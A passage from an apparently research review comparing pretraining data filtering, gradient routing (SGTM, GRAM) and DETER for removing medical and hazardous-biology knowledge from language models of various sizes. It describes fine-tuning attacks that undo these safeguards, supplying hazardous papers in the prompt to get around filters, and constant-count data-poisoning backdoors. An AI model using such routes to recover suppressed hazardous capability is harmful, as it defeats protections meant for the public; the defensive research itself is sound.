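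The way they measured medical loss probably favors token filtering. They removed non-medical tokens from the test articles with the same labeling method they had used to train the filter, so the score mostly covers the kind of token the filter was designed to catch and gives less weight to medical knowledge that the labels miss. They also acknowledge that a test of token prediction is unusually favorable to loss masking, which directly prevents training on those predictions, so they tested the largest models on exams and open-ended questions as well.

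Models trained on protein sequences instead of text show a similar trend. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins, and the larger models tended to lose more on all three evaluations. Viral proteins are much closer to a real biological hazard than general medicine is. They are easier to identify than hazardous passages in web text because a database can label each protein by its source organism.

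### Exams and written answers at 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford tested only their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions. They first fine-tuned these models on about 122,000 multiple-choice examples to teach them the format, then tested them on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

All the filtered models scored around chance on both exams. Their scores on the MMLU subjects outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably, and token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. The models with token filtering did worse than the one with document filtering on MedQA-USMLE and on MMLU's medical subjects, but the differences were small compared with the gap between a 30-fold and a 7,000-fold slowdown. The exam scores don't reflect much of that gap, because losing more knowledge doesn't lower a score that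 is already at chance.

The methods differ more clearly in written answers. The team trained chat versions of the models and asked them common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. The main text reports that token filtering made the replies four times less relevant and coherent and ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while the chart's caption gives three times less relevant and coherent and up to 20 times less correct. Either way, token filtering had a much larger effect than document filtering. All the models did about equally well on general instructions with the medical ones removed, though this result comes from a single random seed.

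The models' answers to a question about how adults get botulism illustrate the scores. The unfiltered model correctly described food contaminated with a particular bacterium. Document filtering left enough knowledge for a vague, partly right answer, which attributed botulism to food but confused it with other kinds of food poisoning. The two forms of token filtering left almost no knowledge. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described a form of cell division.

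These confident but nonsensical answers are a problem for ordinary users, as RMU's wrong answers are, although Rathi and Radford could still train token-filtered models to refuse medical questions. Because the exam results and written answers come from only one model size, the claim that filtering gets more effective with scale is based only on how well the models predict text.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, loss masking was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. A developer who filters only the final stage of training should therefore expect much weaker suppression. Rathi and Radford also see an advantage in this, because a company could train one filtered model for the public, then continue training a copy on the excluded text for trusted users, without starting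 from scratch.

### How much fine-tuning undoes a filter

If the weights are public, an attacker can train the model on the missing text. Rathi and Radford measured how much training it takes to undo the filtering by fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. As a share of pretraining, the amount needed fell with model size for every method.

As models grew, resistance to attack fell fastest for RMU, which was applied to the unfiltered models. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal, three times fewer than undoing loss masking and 1.5 times fewer than undoing document filtering. Filtering's advantage over RMU therefore widens as models grow, even though both become easier for an attacker to undo.

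RMU was the least durable method, although a developer who compared only the losses before the attack would have picked it. In one example, its starting loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of token removal and close to the loss from random guessing over a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Most of this advantage disappeared after a couple of fine-tuning steps. The filtered models started with a much lower loss, but their loss fell gradually.

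RMU's fixed settings may have made its decline steeper, but a loss that high suggests that RMU was not too weak. Its effect was large but shallow, which is consistent with the attacks on RMU in trained 7-billion-parameter models, which recovered most of the suppressed answers.

Glarou and Jaggi repeated the attack on their own filtered models and reported the number of tokens it used, so both measures can be compared directly. The table adds the number of attack tokens per million pretraining tokens, calculated from the 20-token rule.

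| Model size | Document filter, tokens to recover | Per million pretraining tokens | Token filter, tokens to recover | Per million pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 58 | 160,000 | 71 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 27 | 180,000 | 40 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 12 | 180,000 | 17 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 5 | 230,000 | 11 |

The number of tokens needed to undo document filtering hardly changes, so its share of pretraining falls mostly because pretraining grows ninefold. Token filtering gets somewhat harder to undo in absolute terms. Undoing it takes 1.3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering at the smallest size and 2.2 times as many at the largest, but the stricter filter at 1.03 billion parameters again accounts for some of this increase. Between 224 and 521 million parameters, where the filter was the same, the multiple stayed at 1.5.

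Rathi and Radford's figures imply a much larger difference at 1.8 billion parameters, where token removal took almost nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering. The larger model could explain part of that, but the two teams also used different optimizers and filter strengths, and Rathi and Radford's test text concentrates on the tokens that their filter targets. Both teams found token filtering more durable, but their results don't establish how much more durable it is or how quickly its advantage grows with model size.

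The absolute amounts in the table are small. A hundred thousand tokens is perhaps a dozen research papers, which is too little to teach a model medicine. The likely explanation is that the unfiltered model, which was trained on educational web pages, is also unfamiliar with the style of PubMed articles. A little fine-tuning teaches the filtered model that style, which lowers its average loss enough to offset its missing knowledge. Measuring recovery this way can rank methods, but it probably understates the work needed to restore useful knowledge.

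### Hazardous biology at 6.9 billion parameters

Testing the hazardous domain itself requires models large enough to learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter. The first 500 billion came from general web text. The last 50 billion were used in an annealing stage, in which developers finish training on higher-quality and more specialized text.

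The filter checks each document in up to two steps. First, a program searches for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 hazardous-biology papers that accompany WMDP. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. A classifier then evaluates the remaining documents to determine which to drop. Because the classifier processes so little of the corpus, filtering added less than 1% to the computation for training.

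The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more blocked terms, which removes 8.4% of documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the annealing stage. The weak filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removes 5.0%. The team replaced the dropped text with other text, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

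The team also changed the test, WMDP-Bio, after finding that a person who knew nothing about biology could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model never sees the options together. The team calculated the probability the model gave each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. The last column of the table averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

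| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Guessing scores 25% on both versions. On multiple choice, the filters removed between 42% and 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When the model couldn't compare the options, the weak filter removed 84% of that advantage and the strong filter removed all of it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If so, much of what the filtered models still get right on multiple-choice questions reflects test-taking skill rather than hazardous knowledge.

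General ability barely changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the score rose from 47.1% to 54.1%. The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points and the strong one by 1.7. The two filters differ too little and too inconsistently on hazardous questions to rank them, since the weak filter did better on multiple choice and the strong one on the other version.

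Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio test, but Zephyr-7B scored only 31% after unlearning with RMU. RMU had evidently disrupted the model's ability to use ordinary clues, such as answer length, as well as its knowledge of biology. Filtering leaves that ability intact, so a filtered model can look less safe than an unlearned one on a multiple-choice test even when it knows less.

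### Resistance over 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout. The team says this is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training safeguards could withstand.

The team mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations whenever it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking beat filtering on the multiple-choice questions before any attack, but it failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores. This matters for open models because most people who fine-tune them have harmless reasons and could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

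The attack's training data gave it an advantage on WMDP, because the benchmark's questions come from the same collection of papers. The models recovered less when the team instead trained them on 150 million tokens of the most hazardous-looking documents that the filter had removed.

These results can't be compared directly with those from smaller models, because the experiments measure different things. A 1.03-billion-parameter model with document filtering matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text after about 100,000 tokens of further training, while the 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted 305 million. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only has to get the model to predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does, which a change of style can largely achieve. O'Brien and colleagues' attacker has to make the model answer questions about particular facts. The larger models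 also trained on four times as much text per parameter, and the target knowledge was much narrower. Deep Ignorance didn't test a second model size in the same way, so it can't show whether filtering gets more or less durable as models grow.

The team doesn't consider 305 million tokens a lot. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands for little extra cost. They think the supply of good hazardous text is a more likely bottleneck, and point out that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, even though the material is deliberately less dangerous than real hazardous information.

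A more basic weakness of filtering is that the model can still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did poorly without the abstract and well with it, so they lacked the facts but could still understand biology. An attacker with a search tool and the right papers could therefore get around the filter without changing the model's weights.

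Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model fixed this in the direct test, because it also disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text in the prompt. But when the team fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract, every combination of defenses failed. Larger models generally make better use of information in the prompt, so this weakness could get worse with size, and a test of only what the model has memorized would not detect it.

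Hazardous biology may also be easier to filter than the narrower topics a developer would actually want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* removed a broad field, since around one document in twelve contained enough blocked terms to be dropped. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes from several studies that filtering gives durable protection when it covers a whole scientific domain, but not when it covers a niche topic. Removing only weapons-relevant virology would be closer to the niche case. The same review lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

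### What the large developers have reported

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic give the most detailed account from a frontier developer in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and the other on an equal amount of unfiltered text. At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered the score on hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin above guessing. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, code, prose, or the chemistry and biology questions closest to the filtered material.

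These results show little about the effect of size. The team doesn't say how large the medium model was and gives no results for other sizes. The unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above chance, whereas even the smallest Qwen2.5 model in the Token Inoculation study started almost 40 points above chance on WMDP's biology questions. Because the model had so little knowledge to remove, the experiment is a weak test of how filtering would work on a model that could really help someone. Chen and colleagues also left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so the experiment doesn't test durability.

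A filter's accuracy on a test set is a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text and measuring the result. The team compared several classifiers on invented examples, and the best was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as hazardous. When they added it as a second check on the real corpus, the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They think this is probably because real web pages differ from the invented examples.

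In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, up to 17 times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the model card, OpenAI had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data. Measuring the filter's effect, and whether it differs between the two sizes, would require an unfiltered model trained in the same way, and OpenAI has not published one.

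Google, Meta and Anthropic have also mentioned filtering the training data of their main models. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed these statements and found that no developer explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the outcome. Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies have the resources for such experiments but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and concerns about copyright.

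The harm that filtering does to useful ability may also change at the scale where these companies work. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text, and found that using no filter can work best when text is limited and computation is plentiful. A large enough model benefits somewhat even from poor text. Rathi and Radford's models never ran short of text, so other text could replace what the filter removed. A developer who has already used most of the available text can't replace what is removed, so each harmless biology paper filtered out by mistake is a permanent loss to the retained domain.

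## Confining target knowledge to removable parameters, from 8 million to 5 billion parameters

Any hazardous document that a data filter misses updates all of the model's parameters. Knowledge localization is meant to limit the damage by confining what the model learns about the target domain to parameters that the developer can delete. Researchers have tested one such method, SGTM, on models of 8 to 254 million parameters, and another, GRAM, on models of 50 million to 5 billion. Both teams report that removal works better in larger models, but part of that trend could come from how they measured removal and set up their experiments.

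### Routing each text to its own parameters

Training a network on a batch of text involves computing a gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Ordinary training uses the gradient to adjust every parameter, whereas gradient routing adjusts only some of them, depending on the subject of the text.

Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Its reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training, take part as follows:

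| Text | Parameters that help predict it | Parameters it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | All | Reserved only |
| Labeled as retained | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

An earlier form of gradient routing, from 2024, blocked gradients during the backward pass, which also distorted the updates to parameters that were supposed to learn. SGTM computes all the gradients as usual and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the model trained with the older method finished with losses that a model trained with simple data filtering had reached a fifth of the way through training.

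The method relies on the reserved parameters to take up most of what the model learns from unlabeled target text, an effect called absorption. To test for this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, and then measured how strongly new, unlabeled stories would change each group of parameters. Spanish stories changed the reserved parameters far more than English stories did. But they changed the other parameters only slightly less than English stories did, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why the model keeps so little Spanish once the reserved parameters are deleted. The team suspects that the direction of the updates also matters.

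### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. The team used Wikipedia's own classifier to label each article with one topic, so biology inside articles on other subjects went unlabeled, as it would in practice.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The filtered models were trained for the same number of steps, so they trained on more of the remaining text. The table shows what share of the original training computation an unmodified model would need to match each result. The adjacent column covers the three extra subjects that the strict filter removed.

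| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM suppressed biology knowledge the most and kept far more knowledge of adjacent subjects than the strict filter did. It lost as much general knowledge as a model would if trained with 5% less computation, though the paper also gives this figure as 6%. The filtered models gained general knowledge because general articles replaced the ones removed.

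The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is harder. SGTM's suppression of biology is equivalent to a slowdown of about 100-fold, compared with 20-fold for the weak filter, but SGTM also removed much more ability in medicine and chemistry. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM has the better trade-off because its biology loss was higher at any given loss on the adjacent subjects. However, they trace that trade-off through checkpoints from a single training run, and SGTM's loss on those subjects never fell as low as the weak filter's final loss. A developer who wants to keep as much medical knowledge as possible could reasonably prefer the weak filter.

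The 1% figure is also less certain than the others. The team fitted its curve to unmodified models of 34 to 254 million parameters, and the smallest used about 1.8% of the largest one's computation, so SGTM's biology loss falls just outside the range of the data. SGTM's advantage doesn't seem specific to biology, since it was similar when the team removed articles on the military and warfare.

Fine-tuning the SGTM model until its biology loss matched the unmodified model's took 92 million tokens of biology. The strictly filtered model took the same number, the weakly filtered model took 85 million, and the RMU model took only 13 million. SGTM's small lead over the weak filter disappeared when the team stopped the filtered model's training early so that both models started fine-tuning with equal general knowledge. SGTM therefore resists this fine-tuning about as well as filtering labeled biology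 out of the training data does.

A developer might also want to keep the model as it was before deletion, for trusted biologists. In the main version, that model performs poorly on biology, with a loss that an unmodified model reaches using 15% of the computation. The team raised this figure to 70% by reserving more hidden units and letting biology text update some shared parameters. After deletion, the figure for the modified version was still only 12%, but it was 1% for the main version, so serving both trusted biologists and other users from one training run weakens suppression somewhat.

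### Leakage from 8 to 64 million parameters

Shilov and colleagues used the bilingual stories to test how SGTM's results change with model size. They left some of the Spanish unlabeled, as if a classifier had missed it, and measured how much knowledge of Spanish remained in the model after they deleted the removable parameters.

To put that knowledge on a scale, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This showed how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach any given Spanish loss. Leakage compares that number with the amount of unlabeled Spanish that the SGTM model saw:

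$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabeled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}$$

In the paper's example, a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabeled, which came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx .007$$

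If a filter missed the same 144 million tokens, its leakage would be 1 by definition, because the model trained on the filtered data would learn from them normally.

Leakage is measured in tokens, so a leakage of .007 doesn't mean that the model kept 0.7% of its Spanish. A model learns much more from the first million tokens of a language than from the last million, because it learns the most common words and the basic grammar first. A small number of tokens can therefore provide a large share of the useful knowledge.

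The team repeated the experiment at about 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, using more training text for larger models. Larger models leaked less at every rate of missing labels. At 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between .005 and .02 even with 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. A filter's leakage is always 1, so by this measure SGTM's advantage over filtering grew with model size.

However, the total amount of leaked Spanish may not have fallen. The largest model trained on about eight times as much text as the smallest, so at the same labeling rate, its training data also contained about eight times as much unlabeled Spanish. The leakage rate would have to fall more than eightfold for the total to be lower.

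At every model size, the reserved part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 hidden units in each layer. Those 64 units were an eighth of each layer's hidden units in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. Excluding the embeddings, which store a vector for every token in the vocabulary, the reserved share of the parameters fell from about 9% to 3%. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* warns that if the reserved part is too small, the model will have to store target knowledge elsewhere. If so, the shrinking share should have increased leakage in the larger models, so it probably doesn't explain the decline in leakage. But the larger models also had more and wider layers, which gave the largest about ten times as many reserved parameters as the smallest.

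The embeddings are a more likely source of bias. Spanish needs many tokens that English stories never use, so the team let both languages update the embeddings and didn't delete the embeddings afterwards. They make up about 83% of the parameters in the smallest model and 40% in the largest. Some of the Spanish that survived deletion may be in the embeddings, and leakage could fall with size partly because embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models.

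The team also measured leakage without a correction it used in the main experiments, to make the model sizes easier to compare. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises its loss even if it still has much of the knowledge. The correction offsets this with a small learned adjustment to each word's score. If deletion disturbs word probabilities more in larger models, their measured leakage would be too low.

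The trend was consistent across four model sizes, so these problems don't invalidate it. But the models were all very small and spanned only an eightfold range in size, and Spanish is far more clearly distinct from English than hazardous virology is from ordinary virology.

### GRAM at seven sizes

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. As Anthropic points out, a company that wants one version with advanced virology and another without it would have to train each separately. Roland and colleagues developed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules, or GRAM, to get several versions from one training run.

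GRAM adds small modules beside the main block of hidden units in every layer, one for each specialist field. The team used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stands in for specialized code. If $E_1$ is the main block, $E_2$ to $E_5$ are the modules and $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{5} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

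The developer sets $m_i$ to 1 to keep a field and to 0 to remove it.

During training, each batch of virology text passes through the shared network and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the shared network only half the time. SGTM never lets labeled target text update the shared layers. Allowing some of these updates helps the model learn the fields it keeps but makes removal less complete. In a small model trained on children's stories, when the team raised the chance of updating the shared network from 0 to 1, the compute ratio (the share of the unmodified model's training needed to reach the same loss) rose from .88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from .69 to .89 on removed ones.

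For a fifth of the general text, GRAM also switches on one module at random, so that the shared network works well whichever modules are active later.

Roland and colleagues trained seven models, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The amount of specialist text was always 1% of the amount of general text, and each module had roughly a tenth as many parameters as the main block. They compared GRAM with filtering and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For LoRA, they trained a model on general text, froze it, and then trained a small add-on for each field.

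The paper makes clear that all three methods kept virology and removed the other three fields, although the team's web summary describes virology as the removed field in this experiment. The table gives the average compute ratio on the removed fields, where lower is better, from Roland and colleagues' project page.

| Model size | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | .665 | .704 | .652 |
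| 100 million | .581 | .599 | .565 |
| 200 million | .540 | .567 | .525 |
| 400 million | .500 | .517 | .489 |
| 800 million | .491 | .494 | .476 |
| 2 billion | .427 | .434 | .415 |
| 5 billion | .419 | .420 | .410 |

As model size increased, every method suppressed the removed fields more relative to the unmodified model. Filtering had a small lead over GRAM at the smallest size, but the lead had almost vanished by 800 million parameters. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs, so the tiny differences there aren't enough to rank the methods.

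LoRA scored lowest at every size, but not necessarily because it isolates knowledge better. The team gave it the same total computation as the other single-run methods, so its base model spent less time on general text. That would weaken it on everything, and its scores on general text are indeed slightly lower:

| Model size | General text: filtering | GRAM | LoRA | Virology: filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
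|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | .927 | .921 | .907 | .902 | .939 | .900 |
| 100 million | .917 | .897 | .885 | .915 | .953 | .909 |
| 200 million | .912 | .900 | .880 | .931 | .956 | .932 |
| 400 million | .937 | .913 | .904 | .885 | .984 | .949 |
| 800 million | .991 | .960 | .948 | .907 | .985 | .951 |
| 2 billion | .969 | .943 | .934 | .962 | 1.018 | .972 |
| 5 billion | .977 | .957 | .942 | 1.006 | 1.506 | 1.048 |

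On general text, all three methods stayed within about 12% of the unmodified model, and GRAM was never more than 0.031 behind filtering. On virology, GRAM did better than filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues suggest that GRAM learns something useful from the other specialist fields, which the filtered model was not trained on. GRAM's training also sampled virology text at three times its share of the data, which probably contributed.

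The 1.506 at 5 billion parameters reflects a change in batch handling that the team made only at that size. The change also applied to filtering and LoRA, so it may have caused part of their rise in virology between 2 and 5 billion.

### Why a falling ratio still leaves a more capable model

Roland and colleagues state that larger models remain better at the removed fields in absolute terms. The compute ratio doesn't show this, and neither does filtering's slowdown. With its modules deleted, the smallest GRAM model performs on those fields like an unmodified model that has completed 70% of its training, and the largest performs like one that has completed 42%. But training the largest takes about 10,000 times as much computation, so 42% of that training still produces a far more capable model.

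The average also combines fields with very different results. At 800 million parameters, GRAM's ratio was .07 for Lisp, .65 for nuclear physics and .76 for cybersecurity. The model lost almost all its knowledge of Lisp but kept most of what it would have learned about cybersecurity. LoRA's ratios followed the same order.

The general training data probably explains the difference. The team removed Lisp from the general code but left the web text unchanged, which includes discussion of computer security and nuclear power. General programming and physics also help a model predict specialist papers. Weapons-relevant virology overlaps heavily with ordinary biology, so it is more like cybersecurity than Lisp. The ratios for each field at other model sizes would show whether removal improves with scale for fields that overlap with general knowledge, or mainly for ones like Lisp.

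The fine-tuning attack needs similar care, because the team used the same sample at every size, and it is a shrinking share of the training text as models grow. These are the compute ratios on the removed fields afterwards:

| Model size | Filtering | GRAM | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1.051 | 1.089 | 1.024 |
| 100 million | .945 | .987 | .936 |
| 200 million | .787 | .843 | .780 |
| 400 million | .661 | .719 | .658 |
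| 800 million | .579 | .613 | .566 |
| 2 billion | .474 | .502 | .459 |
| 5 billion | .449 | .448 | .437 |

The attack completely undid all three methods at 50 million parameters but raised their ratios by only about .03 at 5 billion. Between 100 million and 2 billion parameters, GRAM recovered slightly more than filtering. The difference disappeared at 5 billion, but the attack barely affected any method at that size, so it is unclear whether they are equally durable.

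The sample was large enough to show when a method's suppression was shallow. At 800 million parameters, it raised the ratio from .46 to .91 for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make nearly random predictions on target text. It raised GRAM's ratio only from .54 to .63. This supports localization over unlearning at that size, although the team didn't run MaxEnt at the other six model sizes.

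GRAM's clearest practical advantage is that one training run produces 16 versions of the model, because each of its four modules can be on or off. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version. At 800 million parameters, with all four add-ons switched on, the ratio on general text dropped from .95 to .76 for LoRA and from .96 to .90 for GRAM, even though GRAM had never trained with all its modules active. GRAM's developers describe the research as preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't applied it to its production models.

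### Do filters need better labels as models grow?

GRAM matched filtering when every specialist document had a correct label. Real classifiers make mistakes, and Shilov and colleagues argue that these matter more at larger model sizes. They base this on data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful documents to a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a particular trigger, stayed nearly the same across these models.

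Suppose that missed hazardous documents work the same way, and that $k$ of them are enough to teach the hazard at any size. If the corpus contains $H$ hazardous documents and the filter misses a share $m$, the developer needs

$$m < \frac{k}{H}$$

If $H$ grows with the corpus, it increases about 43-fold over the range that Souly and colleagues tested, and the largest share that the filter can miss would have to fall by the same factor. SGTM's falling leakage would then be especially valuable, because filtering would become harder as localization became more effective.

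The analogy is weak, though, because a backdoor is one narrow association between a trigger and a behavior, and an attacker writes every poisoned document to teach it. Weapons-relevant virology consists of many facts and techniques, spread across papers that different people wrote for other purposes. A model would learn the contents of a few missed papers, but there is no reason to expect a fixed number of papers to cover the whole field. Shilov and colleagues extend the finding to "malicious or mislabeled samples", but Souly and colleagues studied only malicious ones.

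The analogy fits better if the hazard depends on one crucial step that a single document could describe. Even then, $H$ may not grow with the corpus. If a large developer has already collected most of the specialist literature, a larger corpus adds mostly harmless text, and the filter can keep missing the same share. The argument applies best to hazardous knowledge that keeps appearing in new web pages and discussions.

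Rathi and Radford are more optimistic about poor classifiers. They find that filtering is very sensitive to labeling errors, but that a developer can compensate by lowering the threshold at which the classifier flags text. They report that even a low-quality classifier can become an effective filter with enough pretraining compute.

Missed documents are still a concern. Lowering the threshold reduces their number but harms performance in the retained domain. It also works only if the classifier gives these documents at least a moderately high score. If the classifier rates a hazardous passage as completely harmless, the developer would have to discard nearly everything to catch it.

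Rathi and Radford also found that token classifiers can improve on the weak labels they learn from, whereas document classifiers can't. Token filtering may therefore be less affected by poor labels than document filtering.

### Localization with missing labels

Localization should outperform filtering most when the classifier misses a lot of the target text. Shilov and colleagues tested this on the bilingual stories at 64 million parameters by varying how much Spanish the classifier caught and how much English it flagged by mistake. Unless the classifier caught all the Spanish, SGTM suppressed Spanish better than filtering did across most of the range tested. Its advantage was largest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Models trained with SGTM usually predicted English less well than those trained on filtered data, but this gap shrank as the classifier got worse.

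When only 1% of the Spanish data was unlabeled, SGTM suppressed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. However, its English was only about as good as that of the model trained with the 99% filter four-fifths of the way through training. A reply to *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* similarly argues that as labels approach completeness, the choice between the methods will depend on their effect on performance, which will probably favor filtering.

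Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of all their data at 400 million parameters. The filtered and LoRA models treated unlabeled text as general text. GRAM kept all its modules active on it, so that the relevant module could learn from it. The team also made the modules much smaller for this test, about an eighth of their usual width. After removing all four specialist fields, the compute ratios were:

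| Method | General text | Removed fields | Removed fields after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | .986 | .851 | .851 |
| LoRA | .986 | .854 | .857 |
| GRAM | .957 | .600 | .760 |

GRAM's lead over filtering on the removed fields was .25, far larger than any difference between them with complete labels, but it did about .03 worse on general text. Fine-tuning on a small sample reduced the lead to .09, so nearly two-thirds of it was easy to undo. Fine-tuning didn't change the filtered model, which had already learned so much from the unlabeled half that it learned nothing more from the sample.

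Roland and colleagues ran this test at only one model size, so the evidence that localization is less affected by missing labels as models grow comes from the leakage experiment. The largest model in that experiment has less than a sixth as many parameters as theirs. GRAM also lets half of its labeled target batches update the shared network, so SGTM's leakage trend may not apply to it.

In both experiments with deliberately missing labels, the researchers chose at random which text to leave unlabeled. That text therefore resembled the labeled text, which should make it easy for the reserved parameters to absorb. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual passages, such as a hazardous technique described in everyday words or in a paper about something else. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment included natural errors of this kind, and SGTM still suppressed biology better than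 either filter. However, they ran that comparison only at 254 million parameters. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as a subject for future research.

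## Training against the target domain during pretraining, from 113 million to 1 billion parameters

DETER filters out text about the target domain and also trains the model to predict some of the removed text badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had suggested that methods for resisting fine-tuning attacks might work better during pretraining than after it. Glarou and Jaggi, at the Swiss university EPFL, tested this in November 2026 with medicine as the target domain and biology as the adjacent one. Undoing DETER took 3 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone at their smallest model size, and 20 times as much at their largest. But part of that increase comes from the choice of denominator, and DETER's advantage over filtering is less certain on medical questions than on medical papers.

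### How DETER works

In the method's first step, a classifier ranks the corpus's documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the tokens are gone. On test documents, this filter removed 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed wasn't medical.

The suppression set is the most medical part of the removed text, equal to 5% of the corpus. The threshold for this set is much stricter than the one for removal, because a harmless document in the set would train the model against useful knowledge. Among the test documents, 94% of those that passed the stricter threshold were medical, but only about half of all the medical documents passed.

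Pretraining then runs as usual on the remaining text, except that every 50 steps the model also takes one step of gradient ascent on the suppression set. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\eta_t$ for the current learning rate and $\ell(\theta; B)$ for the loss on a batch of text $B$. Leaving out how the optimizer processes the gradient, the ordinary step and the suppression step are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta; B_{\text{retained}}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta; B_{\text{target}})$$

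The constant $c$ sets the strength of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set it to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest. One extra step in 50 adds about 2% to the computation.

Gradient ascent reduced a finished model to gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but in DETER, ordinary training follows every suppression step and can repair much of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six gentler objectives at 113 million parameters. One stopped lowering a token's probability once the token was less likely than a random guess, and another trained the model to imitate an early checkpoint of itself that had learned little medicine. Gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance to fine-tuning and loss on general text, and it still seemed ahead at 224 million parameters.

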